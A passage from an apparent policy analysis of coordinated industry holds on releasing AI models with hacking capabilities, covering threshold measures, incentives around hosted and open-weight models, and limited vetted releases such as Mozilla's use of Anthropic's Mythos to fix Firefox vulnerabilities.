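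Perplexity would be a poor measure for deciding which models to hold over hacking concerns. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that developers use different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to combine several measures. If the dispute is about one attack, the joint body could more simply run that attack on each signatory's newest model and hold any model that succeeds.

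The hold also has to cover hosted models that are already on sale. If it covered only unreleased models, a developer would gain by launching before anyone found the problem. Even with that rule, a developer that was behind would have reason to favour long holds, since it could catch up while the leader waited. A simultaneous hold fails once a comparable open-weight model is public, whether or not that model's developer signed the agreement.

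#### Letting some users in

Developers lose less by waiting if they can release a model to some customers in the meantime. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that when the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, Altman told staff that it would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. If sales to vetted users add half a unit to the value of waiting together, the $\delta$ needed to sustain a hold falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

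A limited release can also give defenders a head start. R&D World reported that in the first month of Project Glasswing, Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. The benefit depends on how quickly users get the fixes, because an attacker with a weaker model can learn about a vulnerability from its published fix. A limited release for cybersecurity should therefore last until users have had time to install the updates, which may take longer than the developers need to settle their dispute over the threshold.

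Vetted access does not work for an open-weight model if the developer gives users the weights, because one leak would make them public. Vetted users would have to use the model through the developer's servers instead.
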